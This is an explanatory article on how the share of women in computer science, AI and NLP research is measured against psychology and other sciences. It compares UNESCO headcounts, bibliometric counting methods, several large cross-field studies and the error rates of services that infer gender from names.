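# The gender gap in computer science and AI research compared with other sciences: the estimates, the sub-fields and the data behind them

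## The comparison, and six ways to count it

The gender gap in science is the difference between the numbers of women and men who do research, and its size depends heavily on the field. Psychology and linguistics have many women, in some counts a majority. Computer science has far fewer, and so does its sub-field artificial intelligence (AI). Most attempts to measure the gap use bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications. *The woman's researcher tale* (González-Salmón, Chinchilla-Rodríguez and Robinson-Garcia, 2024) reviews 251 publications on the subject from about thirty years of work.

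*Gender Gap in Natural Language Processing Research* (2020), by Saif Mohammad of the National Research Council Canada, found that women were about 29% of first authors on papers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language. For comparison, women are around 30% of scientists worldwide across all areas of research, but the reported percentages are much lower in many sub-fields of computer science and much higher in psychology and linguistics.

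All of that may well be true, but the reference figures come from very different sources. The 30% goes back to UNESCO, which collects official statistics on people who work in research. For psychology, Mohammad cited "Men: A growing minority", a 2011 article in *gradPSYCH*, a magazine for graduate students. For linguistics, the source was a 2017 report by the Linguistic Society of America on the state of the subject in higher education. Mohammad's own NLP figure came from the names on papers. Women can easily be a majority of a field's students but a minority of its authors, so a gap between two such figures could reflect who works in the two fields, or only a difference in who was counted.

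### People employed in research

UNESCO's figure is a headcount of people employed as researchers, full-time or part-time, whether or not they publish. Its definition of a researcher comes from the Frascati Manual, the international handbook for research and development (R&D) statistics. The definition covers professionals who conceive or create new knowledge, including people who develop software or instruments for companies as well as university scientists.

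The newest worldwide figure is for 2022, when women were 31.1% of researchers, according to the United Nations' *Science for Inclusive Futures for Women and Girls*, a page for the February 2026 International Day of Women and Girls in Science. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Towards gender equality in scientific organizations* (2026), a report from a network of science academies and two partner bodies, compares it with 29.4% for 2012. Sources describe the group it covers differently. The United Nations applies the figure to "researchers" and the InterAcademy Partnership to the "global scientific workforce", while the Society of Women Engineers' *Global STEM Workplace* attributes it to UNESCO's Institute for Statistics and says it covers researchers and R&D personnel. Under all of these descriptions, it is a share of people in jobs, not of authors on papers.

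It is also less precise than its decimal point suggests. UNESCO's *The Gender Gap in Science* (2024), a fact sheet with data up to 2021, puts the world figure at 31.7%, using everything that 147 countries had reported since 1996. When UNESCO's statisticians restricted the calculation to the 95 countries that had reported headcounts between 2018 and 2021, they got 33.7%. The choice of countries alone therefore moves the world figure by two percentage points, more than the whole rise that the InterAcademy Partnership reports for the decade to 2022.

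The change from 31.7% for 2021 to 31.1% for 2022 is not good evidence of a decline either. The fact sheet gives 30.9% for 2011 and the newer series gives 29.4% for 2012, and a real fall of 1.5 percentage points in one year is hard to believe for a workforce of millions. More likely, UNESCO changed the countries or the method between the two releases, in which case figures from the two do not form a single trend.

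Data from some very large research systems fit the definition badly or not at all. The United States and Canada do not report internationally comparable data on women researchers, so UNESCO gives no regional figure for North America. China reports all R&D personnel, a broader category that includes technicians and support staff. India reports full-time equivalents, which measure working time instead of people. A lecturer who spends half of her hours on research counts as one person in a headcount and half a person in full-time equivalents. Of the 195 countries that have ever reported on their scientific workforce, 98 supplied nothing for 2018 to 2021. These gaps matter for a comparison with AI because much AI research comes from the United States and China.

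Regional shares also vary widely around the world average. UNESCO's figures for 2021 range from 25.9% in South and West Asia and 26.8% in East Asia and the Pacific to 44.4% in Latin America and the Caribbean and 49.6% in Central Asia. Whether 44.4% counts as parity depends on the definition. UNESCO's world map uses a parity band of 45% to 55%, which Latin America and the Caribbean just misses. The InterAcademy Partnership uses "gender balance" for any share between 40% and 60%.

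A headcount includes many people who seldom publish. In most member countries of the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich economies, companies do most of the R&D. The OECD's *The gap between male and female researchers is widest in business R&D* (2026) puts women at 35.7% of all researchers on average in 2023, but at only about a quarter of researchers in companies, a share that has changed little in two decades. Company researchers often have no reason to publish, or are not free to. Those who do not publish lower women's share of the headcount but do not affect their share of authors, so a country could have a higher share of women among its authors than among its researchers.

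Women's share is higher in wider categories. According to European Commission data that the InterAcademy Partnership cites, women were 34% of scientists in the European Union as of 2024 and 48% of those who gained doctorates. Eurostat's *Women made up 41% of EU scientists & engineers in 2025* (2026) reports 8.2 million women out of 20.2 million people, or 41%. The seven-point difference reflects Eurostat's much larger category, which includes people in scientific and technical professions who do no research, rather than a year of rapid progress.

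### People who publish, and names on papers

Most figures for single fields come from bibliographic databases, which are indexes of publications. Web of Science and Scopus are commercial databases that cover all of science. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar also cover all of science and are free to use. PubMed specialises in medicine and the life sciences, and the ACL Anthology, which Mohammad used, holds NLP papers. For each publication, these databases normally list the title, year, journal or conference, and authors' names in order.

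All of these counts leave out researchers who published nothing or published only in places that the database does not index. Computer scientists publish much of their work in conference proceedings, so an index built mainly around journals will show only part of the field. Databases also contain entries that are not research. The ACL Anthology, for example, lists forewords, schedules and invited talks, which Mohammad removed before counting.

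A researcher can count either people or names from the same database. Counting people first requires author name disambiguation, which means deciding which papers belong to the same person, because two authors may share a name and one author may appear under several versions of it. Many studies then keep only active authors, meaning people who published at least a minimum number of papers in a given period. A high minimum removes people who wrote a single paper as students and then left research, which lowers the share of women if women leave earlier than men.

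An authorship is one name on one paper, so a person with five papers has five authorships. Counting authorships is easier than counting people, because nobody has to work out which names belong to the same person. The Centre for Science and Technology Studies at Leiden University counts this way in its ranking of universities, according to a review by González-Salmón and colleagues. This method gives more weight to people who publish more.

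Databases do not record authors' gender, so almost all of these studies infer it from first names and leave out the names they cannot classify. They also treat gender as binary, so non-binary researchers are either missing from the figures or counted in the wrong group.

### Three papers, six answers

A made-up example shows how much the choice of count can change a figure. Suppose a field produced three papers in a year. Ana, Ben, Carl and Dev wrote the first, Ben and Carl the second, and Eve and Ana the third, with their names listed in that order. Ana and Eve are women.

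| What the study counts | Women | Total | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who published | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| Authorships (full counting) | 3 | 8 | 37.5% |
| Papers, each divided among its authors (fractional counting) | 1.25 | 3 | 41.7% |
| First authors | 2 | 3 | 67% |
| Last authors | 1 | 3 | 33% |
| Papers with at least one woman | 2 | 3 | 67% |

Every figure in the last column is correct, and every row covers the same field with the same members. The first-author and last-author shares still differ by 33 percentage points. A reader who took each share from a different study, and believed that the studies described two different fields, would mistake this difference for a gap between fields.

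An example with only three papers exaggerates the effect of the counting method. Over tens of thousands of papers the results usually differ less. In Mohammad's NLP data, the share of women among last authors was about four points below their share among all authors, which is still enough to matter when two fields are only a few points apart.

If the study kept only people with at least two papers, Dev and Eve would drop out, and one of the remaining three people, or 33%, would be a woman. If the field also employed Fay, a woman who published nothing that year and so would be missing from that year's bibliographic data, a headcount would include three women among six researchers, or 50%.

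**Why people and authorships differ.** The women in the example have 1.5 authorships each on average and the men have 1.67, so women's share falls from 40% of people to 37.5% of authorships. In general, if women are a proportion *p* of the people, and the average woman has *a* authorships and the average man *b*, then

women's share of authorships = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

The two shares agree only when *a* equals *b*. A field where men publish more than women will look more male in a count of authorships than in a count of people. The extra gap reflects a real difference in output, but a study that reports only authorships cannot separate it from a difference in the number of men and women.

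**Why full and fractional counting differ.** Under full counting every author of a paper counts as one, however many authors there are, so the four-author paper in the example has twice the weight of each two-author paper. Under fractional counting each paper counts as one, and its authors divide it equally. Ana gets a quarter of the first paper, and she and Eve share the whole of the third, which makes 1.25 papers out of three. Write *n* for the number of authors on a paper and *s* for the share of women among them. The fractional figure is then simply the average of *s* over all papers, and the full figure is

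average of *s* + cov(*n*, *s*) / average of *n*.

Here cov(*n*, *s*), the covariance, is positive if women's share tends to be higher on papers with many authors and negative if it tends to be lower. In the example it is negative, and the correction of −4.2 points lowers 41.7% to 37.5%. If every paper in a field has the same number of authors, the covariance is zero and the two methods give the same result. The results can differ greatly in a field where most papers have three authors and a few have hundreds, because those few may supply a big part of the total under full counting.

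**First and last authors.** In many fields the first author did most of the work and the writing, and the last author is the senior researcher who led it. Mohammad adds that first authors in NLP are often students. The share of women among first authors therefore better indicates who is entering a field, while the share among last authors better indicates who runs its research groups. A low last-author share can reflect who entered the field twenty years ago as much as what happens in it today.

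The convention does not hold in communities that list authors alphabetically, including much of mathematics and theoretical computer science, so the first position there does not indicate who did what. Some papers have two or more joint first authors, which Mohammad did not track. Single-author papers also need a rule, since the same person is both first and last author.

**Papers with at least one woman.** This figure is the easiest to misread because it rises with team size even if the share of women stays the same. If women are 25% of a field's authors and teams form at random, the chance that a paper by *n* people has at least one woman is 1 − 0.75ⁿ, which is 44% for teams of two, 68% for four and 90% for eight. A field with large teams can therefore look far more open to women than one with small teams, even when both have the same share of women.

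González-Salmón and colleagues list other measures that work paper by paper. Some studies classify a whole paper by the gender of its first author, others compute the percentage of women among each paper's authors, and one takes the ratio of women to men on each paper, which is undefined for a paper with no men, like Eve and Ana's. They advise researchers to state the unit of analysis and to compare a result only with others that use the same unit. They suspect that studies of gender in science contradict each other partly because researchers neglect this rule. Mohammad's comparison does not follow it, because it compares a count of authors with a benchmark drawn from a headcount, a magazine article and a learned society's report.

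## Counts that cover all fields of science

Several teams since 2013 have counted every field by one method. This avoids the main fault in Mohammad's comparison, because the figures for computer science and psychology come from the same database and years and follow the same rules. All the teams find a smaller share of women in computer science, or in the group of fields that includes it, than in psychology or the social sciences. The shares themselves vary widely between counts. Women are 33% of psychologists in one count and more than half of psychology's authors in another.

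### The main counts

The older baseline, from 2013, covers 5.5 million Web of Science research articles and reviews published from 2008 to 2012, with 27.3 million authorships. Women held 31% of the authorships with a classifiable name under full counting and slightly less than 30% under fractional counting. Articles with a man as first author outnumbered those with a woman by 1.93 to 1, so women were about 34% of first authors. Men dominated computer science, engineering, mathematics, philosophy and economics, while women dominated nursing, education and social work.

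In *Historical comparison of gender inequality in scientific careers across countries and disciplines*, Huang, Gates and colleagues (2020) counted people instead of names in the same database. They rebuilt the publication records of 7.9 million scientists, inferred a gender for about 3 million, and kept the 1.52 million whose publishing careers ended between 1955 and 2010. Women made up 27% of this group, ranging from 15% in mathematics, physics and computer science to 33% in psychology. Using only finished careers let the team compare whole working lives, but it left out everyone still publishing after 2010. The sample also systematically lacks authors from China, Japan, Korea, Brazil, Malaysia and Singapore.

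Elsevier, which owns Scopus, counts what it calls active researchers. Van der Linden, Roberge and colleagues (2024), in *Progress Toward Gender Equality in Research & Innovation*, put women at 41% of them worldwide in 2022. Elsevier's press release, *Latest Elsevier Gender Equality Study Reveals 20 Years Of Progress* (2024), gives 28% for 2001, and 33% for the physical sciences in the newest data. Mirit Eldor, a managing director at Elsevier, said in a Technology Networks interview, *Despite Progress, Research and Innovation Still Lack Gender Equality*, that women contribute only 35% of published research and are still between 20% and 29% of researchers in mathematics, engineering and computer science. Axios' *Where in the world the women scientists are* (2024) gives 27% for mathematics and 28% for engineering between 2018 and 2022, and reports that women had achieved parity in psychology.

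Elsevier's 41% is about ten percentage points above UNESCO's 31.1% for the same year, although both describe women's share of the world's researchers. Much of the difference probably comes from company researchers, who are mostly men and count towards UNESCO's figure even if they never publish. The two figures also cover different countries. Axios reports that Elsevier left China out of its analysis, but this seems to apply only to the comparison of countries, since the International Publishers Association says the world figure includes all researchers whose gender Elsevier could infer.

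Jemielniak and Wilamowski (2024), in *Gender Gap in All Academic Fields Over Time*, started from 31,219 journals listed in Scopus and sampled up to 100 articles per journal from Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, for each of the years 2001, 2006, 2011, 2016 and 2021. They don't describe linking articles by the same person, so their figures are women's shares of authorships. In 2021 women's share was above 50% only in psychology and nursing. It was below 22% in mathematics and physics, and slightly above 24% in engineering.

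Jaramillo, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic comparison of gender inequality in scientific rankings across disciplines*, analysed over 80 million papers published from 1975 to 2020 and indexed in Semantic Scholar, sorted into 19 fields. Women are 32.5% of the people in the data (4.4 million women and 9.2 million men). Their share is lowest in physics, geology and mathematics, at 14%, and highest in psychology, at 39%. Computer science is in the low group, with engineering and materials science.

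The largest and newest count, *Female participation in science in the past 125 years* (Bittmann and Bornmann, 2026), covers 223 million OpenAlex publications from 1900 to 2025. For each publication, they divided the number of women by the number of authors whose names had been classified by gender, which amounts to fractional counting. The share of women rose from about 10% in the 1910s to over 40% in recent years. The recent share was close to 50% in the health sciences, about 45% in the social and life sciences, and just over 30% in the physical sciences.

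They report only these four domains. OpenAlex puts computer science in the physical sciences, along with fields such as chemistry and environmental science, and psychology in the social sciences, along with economics and business. The gap of about 15 points between the two domains is therefore a poor guide to the gap between computer science and psychology.

*Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?* (2026) has a much smaller count, which covers journal articles from the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of research at British universities. In psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience, 3,541 articles had a woman as first author and 3,545 had a man, so women were 50.0% of first authors. In computer science and informatics, the numbers were 546 and 2,391, or 18.6% women. The share was 18.5% in physics and 16.4% in mathematics.

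| Count | Database and years | Unit | Computer science, or nearest fields | Psychology, or nearest fields | All fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of 2013 | Web of Science, 2008–2012 | Papers, divided among authors | Men dominate | — | Under 30% |
| Huang and colleagues | Web of Science, careers that ended 1955–2010 | People | 15% | 33% | 27% |
| van der Linden and colleagues | Scopus, 2022 | People | 20–29%, with mathematics and engineering | Parity | 41% |
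| Jemielniak and Wilamowski | Crossref, for journals in Scopus, 2021 | Authorships | Mathematics and physics under 22%, engineering just over 24% | Over 50% | — |
| Jaramillo and colleagues | Semantic Scholar, 1975–2020 | Papers with at least one woman | In the lowest group; physics 14% | 39% | 32.5% of people |
| Bittmann and Bornmann | OpenAlex, latest years | Papers, divided among authors | Physical sciences just over 30% | Social sciences about 45% | Over 40% |
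| *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?* | UK research assessment | First authors of journal articles | 18.6% | 50.0%, with psychiatry and neuroscience | — |

Counts for the most recent years agree fairly well, even when they use different databases and units. Elsevier reports 41% for all fields and 33% for the physical sciences, while Bittmann and Bornmann report over 40% and just over 30%.

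The last column is a poor benchmark for computer science, however, because medicine makes up so much of it. Medicine has the most researchers and the most papers of the 19 fields in Jaramillo and colleagues' data. *Women in Science* (2024), a count of European scientists in Scopus, covers 14 disciplines of science, technology, engineering, mathematics and medicine. It omits psychology, yet women were still 40.2% of the scientists who published in 2023. Comparing computer science with "science as a whole" is therefore partly comparing it with medicine and biology, which have larger shares of women.

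### Why psychology ranges from 33% to over 50%

The age of the papers explains most of the range. Huang and colleagues' 33% covers people who had stopped publishing by 2010, some of them decades earlier. Across all fields, women's share of active authors in their data rose from 12% in 1955 to 35% in 2005, so a figure that pools the whole period must be well below the latest one. *Sustainable Development Goals in Psychology* (2025), which covers a century of publications from the American Psychological Association, reports a similar figure, with women making up 34% of an article's authors on average.

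Counts with later papers give higher figures. Jaramillo and colleagues, whose count starts in 1975, report 39%. *Survivors in science* (2025) covers 41,424 scientists with long careers, who have written more than two million articles. Women make up 47.9% of the psychologists in this sample, compared with 33.9% of the whole sample. The British figure, from an assessment first held in 2014, is 50.0%. Jemielniak and Wilamowski's figure of over 50% is for 2021 alone.

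Counting over a long period does not always lower women's share much. In the European data, women were 39.4% of everyone who published between 1990 and 2023 and 40.2% of those who published in 2023. The shares are close because 684,000 of the 1.74 million people in the longer count were still publishing in its last year. The effect is large for Huang and colleagues because their rule about finished careers excludes people who are still publishing.

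Whether a study counts people or authorships cannot explain the range. Counting authorships normally lowers women's share, but Jemielniak and Wilamowski counted authorships and got the higher figure. If they had counted people, their figure would probably have been even further from 33%.

Jemielniak and Wilamowski's sampling rule could have made their figure too high or too low. They took at most 100 articles per journal per year, so a journal that published thousands has the same weight as one that published 100. Suppose a field has two journals whose articles all have the same number of authors. One publishes 1,000 articles a year and women are 30% of its authors, while the other publishes 100 and women are 60%. Women's share of all authorships in the field is 32.7%, but a sample of 100 articles from each journal gives 45%. The result would be too low if the larger journal had the higher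 share of women. The sample is also not random within a journal, because they took the first 100 articles entered in the database.

They also counted each journal in every field Scopus assigns it to. A journal on the psychology of nursing could count towards both psychology and nursing, the two fields with the most women, and a medical informatics journal could raise the figure for computer science. This rule makes fields that share many journals look more alike, so it probably narrows the gap between computer science and the health-related fields.

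Women's share of a field varies so much between counts that subtracting a figure in one count from a figure in another can produce very different gaps. Huang and colleagues' 33% for psychology is only four points above the top of Elsevier's range for computer science, while Jemielniak and Wilamowski's 50.0% for psychology is about 35 points above Huang and colleagues' 15% for computer science. Within a single count, the gap between the two fields is 18 points in Huang and colleagues (33% against 15%) and 31 points in Jemielniak and Wilamowski (50.0% against 18.6%). The second gap is larger because the newer count has a much higher share of women in psychology and only a slightly higher share in computer science. This is consistent with Jemielniak and Wilamowski's finding that the distance between the fields with the most and the fewest women grew between 2001 and 2021, even as women's share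 rose almost everywhere.

### What a journal sample misses in computer science

The 2013 baseline, the British table and Jemielniak and Wilamowski's sample include only journals, so they leave out conference proceedings, where much computer science research is published. Bittmann and Bornmann selected journal articles, books, book chapters and preprints from OpenAlex, so their count includes a conference paper only if OpenAlex labels it as one of these. Some proceedings appear as books, so their papers can be labelled as chapters.

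*Survivors in science* groups psychology with the natural sciences because psychologists publish in similar ways, mainly in journals. A comparison that uses only journals therefore covers nearly all of psychology but only part of computer science.

Journal samples give too little weight to AI, the area that is changing computer science most quickly, because AI researchers publish heavily at conferences. *Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science* (2026), which covers both conferences and journals, reports that computer science produces roughly a tenth of the world's research output. The field's output grew by 21% between 2015 and 2019, and AI and robotics grew especially fast.

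Leaving out conferences could make the share of women too low or too high. First authors at conferences are often students, and women are better represented among junior researchers, so the omission could lower the figure. But journals include more work on the border with medicine, education and other subjects that have more women, which could raise it. *Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science* cites estimates that women are 15% to 30% of computer science authors worldwide. The British figure of 18.6%, from journals alone, is within that range, but the range is too wide to rule out a large error.

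Huang and colleagues repeated their analysis of careers using two more databases, Microsoft Academic Graph and DBLP, a computer science index that includes conference papers. In both, men and women again published about the same number of papers per year. This supports their results on careers but does not show what share of computer scientists are women.

### "Papers authored by women"

Jaramillo and colleagues' 14% for physics and 39% for psychology are the percentages of papers with at least one woman author, so they aren't directly comparable with Huang and colleagues' 15% and 33%, which are shares of authors. Jaramillo and colleagues give this definition in their results, but their abstract describes the figures as the percentage of papers "authored by women". A paper by one woman and five men therefore counts as authored by women and also as authored by men.

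If the definition is exact and 14% of physics papers have at least one woman author, then women are only about 5% of physics authors, assuming that teams of three form at random (1 − 0.86^(1/3)). The same calculation gives 15% for psychology. Every other count has far more women in both fields. The share of papers with a woman author is closer to women's share of authors when papers have one author, or when only one author has a classifiable name. Both cases must be common in data that go back to 1975, but probably not common enough to explain the difference from the other counts.

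Two details in the paper suggest the figures may be closer to a share of people. First, when the team examines the most-cited researchers in physics, it uses the same 14% as women's share of the field. Second, medicine ranks seventh of the 19 fields on the measure for papers but third on the percentage of women among authors. Medical papers tend to have many authors, so one would expect medicine to rank higher on the measure for papers.

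The ranking of fields is safer to use than the percentages, because psychology is at the top and the physical sciences, engineering and computer science are at the bottom whichever reading is right. If the stated definition is right, though, women's average share of a paper's authors in psychology would be lower than the reported 39%.

### Career length and the step from people to authorships

In Huang and colleagues' data, men published 13.2 papers on average over their careers and women published 9.6, or 27% fewer. If women are 27% of the scientists in this sample, they would have only about 21% of the authorships at these averages. Their share would therefore be about six points lower in a count of authorships than in a count of people.

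Huang and colleagues traced most of the productivity gap to career length. The average man published for 11.0 years and the average woman for 9.3. In any given year, 10.8% of active women published their last paper, compared with 9.0% of active men. To test this explanation, the team paired each woman with a man from the same discipline, and the gap was 31.0%. When they also required the two careers to be exactly the same length, it fell to 7.8%. In a second test, they shortened men's careers to imitate women's dropout rates, and the gap fell from 27.4% to 9.0%, so dropout accounts for about two thirds of it. Matching cannot rule out causes that the database does not record.

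Huang and colleagues also report that women and men publish at almost the same annual rate, 1.33 and 1.32 papers per year. They averaged individual rates, so someone who published briefly counts as much as someone who published for forty years. If the rates are this close, counting authorships and counting people in a single year would give similar shares. But dividing the average number of papers by the average career length gives 1.20 papers per year for men and 1.03 for women, probably because people with the longest careers also publish the most per year, and men are overrepresented among them. In the most productive fifth of authors, men published 37% more papers than women, while in the least productive fifth women published more.

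Elsevier's figures show the same pattern in recent data. If women are 41% of researchers and contribute 35% of output, the average woman contributes about 23% less than the average man. *Women Make Steps Forward in the STEM Research Landscape* (Soochan, 2024), which summarises the Elsevier report, gives women's share of researchers in science and technology as 42% at the early-career stage and 26% at the most advanced stage. Senior researchers are usually authors on more papers per year, so in a field with few senior women, women will make up a smaller share of authorships than of researchers, even if women and men at the same stage publish equally.

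The difference between women's share of researchers and their share of authorships varies by field. In applied physics, men's careers were only 2.6% longer than women's, and the gap in total papers was 7.8%. In biology and chemistry, men's careers were 19.2% longer, and the gap was more than 35%. If women were 40% of the researchers in a field, they would have 38% of the authorships with the gap of applied physics and 30% with the gap of biology and chemistry. A study of authorships would therefore report an eight-point difference between two fields with the same share of women.

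Newer careers may not follow the same pattern. Boekhout, van der Weijden and Waltman (2021) traced the publication careers of almost six million researchers. Sánchez-Jiménez, Guerrero-Castillo and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of the distribution of authorship by gender in scientific output*, report that their results agree with that study in showing that women's careers were shorter among people who began around 2000, but that the difference shrank for later starters. This evidence is limited because Sánchez-Jiménez and colleagues kept only authors with at least three papers, which removes many of the shortest careers. Their data also end in 2022, so someone who started in 2015 cannot have a career of more than eight years, and differences that develop later do not yet show.

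### Full and fractional counting in practice

The 2013 baseline is one of the few sources that allow a direct comparison of full and fractional counting. Women's share was 31% under full counting and slightly under 30% under fractional counting, which means that their share was slightly higher on papers with many authors.

Sánchez-Jiménez and colleagues, who analysed 212.6 million authorships in Scopus from 2003 to 2022, use the term "full counting" in an unusual sense. They count a paper once for women if it has at least one woman author and once for men if it has at least one man. A paper by one woman and nine men therefore adds one to each count. Full counting in the usual sense, which they call "complete counting", would add one for women and nine for men.

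By their version of full counting, women appear on 28.9 million papers and men on 42.6 million. Women's part of the sum is 40.4%, but the sum counts every paper with both women and men twice, so this is not a share of papers or of authorships. Most of the nine-point gap between this figure and the fractional figure of 31.5% comes from the unusual definition, not from the difference between full and fractional counting.

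| What Sánchez-Jiménez and colleagues counted | Share of women |
|---|---|
| Papers with at least one woman, as a share of that number plus papers with at least one man | 40.4% |
| Authors | 37.9% |
| First authors | 35.3% |
| Papers, each divided among its authors (fractional counting) | 31.5% |
| Authors of single-author papers | 30.5% |
| Corresponding authors | 30.4% |
| Last authors | 26.3% |

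The table leaves out single-author papers in the rows for first, last and corresponding authors. The corresponding author handles correspondence about a paper and often led the work. Apart from the 40.4%, the biggest differences come from which author is counted. First and last authors are nine points apart, several times the difference between full and fractional counting in the baseline. Authors and fractional papers are more than six points apart because, as in Huang and colleagues' data, women average fewer papers than men. Women have 0.44 fractional papers each, about 25% less than the 0.59 for men.

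The figures are also averages over twenty years in which women's share rose steadily. Sánchez-Jiménez and colleagues fitted a straight line to the fractional share and found an annual rise of 1.87% of its average, or about 0.6 percentage points. The line passes through the average of 31.5% in the middle of the period and reaches roughly 37% by 2022. Bittmann and Bornmann, who also used fractional counting, found a share of over 40% for recent years, which is much closer to 37% than to 31.5%.

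Databases can give slightly different results even when the unit is the same. In Scopus, women's share among corresponding authors is about one percentage point below their fractional share. In OpenAlex, Bittmann and Bornmann found that women have been slightly overrepresented among corresponding authors since about 2004. Both differences are small, and the two teams treat single-author papers differently.

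## How gender is read from names, and what that does to a field's figure

Almost every count of authors by gender relies on guessing gender from first names. This mislabels some men as women and some women as men, and it leaves a large group of authors without a label. Mislabeling and missing labels can both move a field's figure by several percentage points. Because they affect some fields more than others, they can also change the gap between two fields.

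### From a name to a gender

Researchers obtain authors' full first names, look them up in a list or an online service, keep the gender labels that meet a confidence threshold, and drop the other authors.

Older records often give only initials, so many people's gender can't be inferred from their names. Web of Science began to include full names in 2007, according to González-Salmón and colleagues. To match first names to genders, some teams use official lists, such as the US Social Security Administration's record of how many girls and boys received each name. Others pay for a service such as Gender API, Genderize or NamSor, which returns the more likely gender and a measure of confidence. Some of these services combine government records with names from social media.

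The same name can belong to women in one country and men in another. Andrea is usually a woman's name in the United States and a man's in Italy. NamSor handles this by using the surname to estimate where a name comes from. Other services accept a country along with the name, but a researcher's name may not come from the country where they work.

Jaramillo and colleagues followed the procedure closely. They looked up first names in Genderize and, if a name belonged to women in some countries and men in others, sent the first name and surname to NamSor. They kept labels with a probability of at least 0.8, dropped the other names, and checked the effect of raising the threshold to 0.9 and 0.95.

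Inferring gender from first names can exclude many authors. *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2020), a paper about ranking methods, started with 17.8 million authors in Semantic Scholar. Removing those with a one-letter first name left about three quarters. The next step kept only authors whose first name belonged to one gender for more than 90% of the Americans who have it, which left about half of the original authors. Women were 43.5% of those remaining.

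Jaramillo and colleagues also used Semantic Scholar and the same general procedure, but women were 32.5% of the people in their data, 11 points lower than in the count based on American names. Their data has 4.4 million women and 9.2 million men, while the count based on American names has 3.9 million women and only 5.1 million men. The difference could come from the list of names, the threshold, the years covered or the release of the database.

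*Gender Trends in Computer Science Authorship* (Wang, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2021) used no threshold and instead added up Gender API's probabilities across authorships. Gender API gave Matthew a 100% chance of being a man's name and Taylor a 55% chance of being a woman's, so each Taylor counted as 0.55 of a woman and 0.45 of a man. With ten authorships by Matthews and ten by Taylors, this gives 5.5 women out of 20, or 27.5%. A threshold of 0.8 would drop every Taylor and give 0%.

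### How often the services are wrong

Santamaría and Mihaljević (2018), in *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services*, tested five services on 7,076 author names from earlier studies. People had already looked up these authors by hand, using sources such as university pages and biographies, and had identified 3,811 men and 1,968 women. Santamaría and Mihaljević calculated the error rates from these 5,779 authors.

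These rates are probably too favourable. The 1,297 authors whom nobody could identify tended to have very common names or to share little about themselves online, and 1,065 of them came from the sample with the most Asian names. The hand-made labels also contained errors. When Santamaría and Mihaljević rechecked 74 names that every service had apparently got wrong, they changed the hand-made label for 46 of them.

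A short formula turns such error rates into an effect on a field's figure. Let *p* be the true share of women among the people who get a label, *a* the fraction of women whom the service labels correctly, and *b* the fraction of men whom it labels correctly. The observed share of women consists of correctly labelled women and wrongly labelled men:

observed share = *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*).

Suppose a name-based method correctly classifies 95% of women and 95% of men. In a field where women's true share is 20%, the measured share is 23%: 19 points from women classified correctly and 4 from men misclassified as women. In a field where the true share is 60%, the measured share is 59%, with 57 points from women and 2 from men. The measured gap between the two fields is 36 points, compared with a true gap of 40.

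The field with fewer women gains more because it has more men to mislabel as women. If *a* and *b* are the same in both fields, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by (*a* + *b* − 1), so random mislabelling of this kind can narrow a gap but cannot create one.

The table applies the formula to Santamaría and Mihaljević's results. The rates for women and men cover only the names that received a label.

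| Service | Women labelled correctly (*a*) | Men labelled correctly (*b*) | Names without a label | A true 20% appears as | A true 60% appears as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender API | 91.1% | 97.0% | 3.0% | 20.6% | 55.8% |
| gender-guesser | 96.5% | 97.8% | 20.1% | 21.0% | 58.8% |
| Genderize | 96.0% | 94.4% | 9.7% | 23.6% | 59.8% |
| NameAPI | 95.6% | 97.1% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 58.5% |
| NamSor | 94.7% | 96.2% | 8.9% | 22.0% | 58.3% |

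Using any one service shrinks the 40-point gap to between 35 and 38 points, and mixing services can shrink it further. If a reader took the computer science figure from a study that used Genderize and the psychology figure from one that used Gender API, the gap would be 32 points.

Santamaría and Mihaljević concluded that Gender API tends to underestimate the number of women and Genderize to overestimate it. This holds for their test set, in which women were 34% of the people with a known gender, but with the error rates in the table, Gender API overstates women's share in any field where the true share is below about 25%. Wang and colleagues cited the benchmark as a sign that their figures might be slightly too low, but in computer science they may well be too high.

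A researcher who knows *a* and *b* can reverse the calculation to recover the true share, but these rates depend on whose names are in the data.

### Chinese names, the hardest case

Santamaría and Mihaljević used NamSor to sort the names by likely origin. All five services were much worse at inferring gender from Asian names than from European ones.

| Service | Wrong labels, European names | Wrong labels, Asian names | Wrong or no label, European names | Wrong or no label, Asian names |
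|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender API | 2.1% | 11.2% | 2.8% | 17.6% |
| gender-guesser | 1.5% | 6.4% | 7.5% | 51.7% |
| Genderize | 2.2% | 12.1% | 5.1% | 32.8% |
| NameAPI | 1.4% | 9.0% | 8.1% | 37.7% |
| NamSor | 2.1% | 9.0% | 2.7% | 34.6% |

The first two columns of figures are percentages of the names that received a label, and the last two are percentages of all names. For most services, the results for African names were between those for the two groups, but there were only 334 African names.

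Names from East and Southeast Asia were harder to classify by gender than those from the rest of the continent, and Chinese names are the best-known problem. The characters in a Chinese given name often indicate whether the person is a woman or a man, but international databases usually print the name in the Latin alphabet, where different characters can have the same spelling. *Wei*, for example, can stand for a character typical of men's names or one typical of women's. A larger list of names does not solve this, because the Latin spelling no longer contains the information.

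Different error rates can make two fields with the same share of women appear to differ. Suppose two fields are each 20% women, one with only European names and the other with only Asian names, and Gender API mislabels women and men equally often. At the error rates in the table, the first field would appear to have 21.3% women and the second 26.7%. Real fields differ less than this in their mix of names, but a field with many Chinese authors and few women will still tend to look less male than it is.

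A strict threshold reduces wrong labels but leaves more names unlabeled. When Santamaría and Mihaljević chose settings that could leave up to 25% of names without a label, Gender API's rate of wrong labels fell from 5.0% to 0.9%. On the sample with the most Asian names, its lowest rate under the same limit was 4.0%.

A threshold also works only if the service reports less confidence for the names it is more likely to get wrong. NamSor and gender-guesser reported almost no confidence in their labels for East Asian names. Genderize reported nearly as much confidence for Asian names as for European ones, although it mislabelled more than five times as many of them. The threshold of 0.8 that Jaramillo and colleagues set for Genderize may therefore have removed fewer doubtful Asian names than intended, and raising it to 0.95 would not fully correct this.

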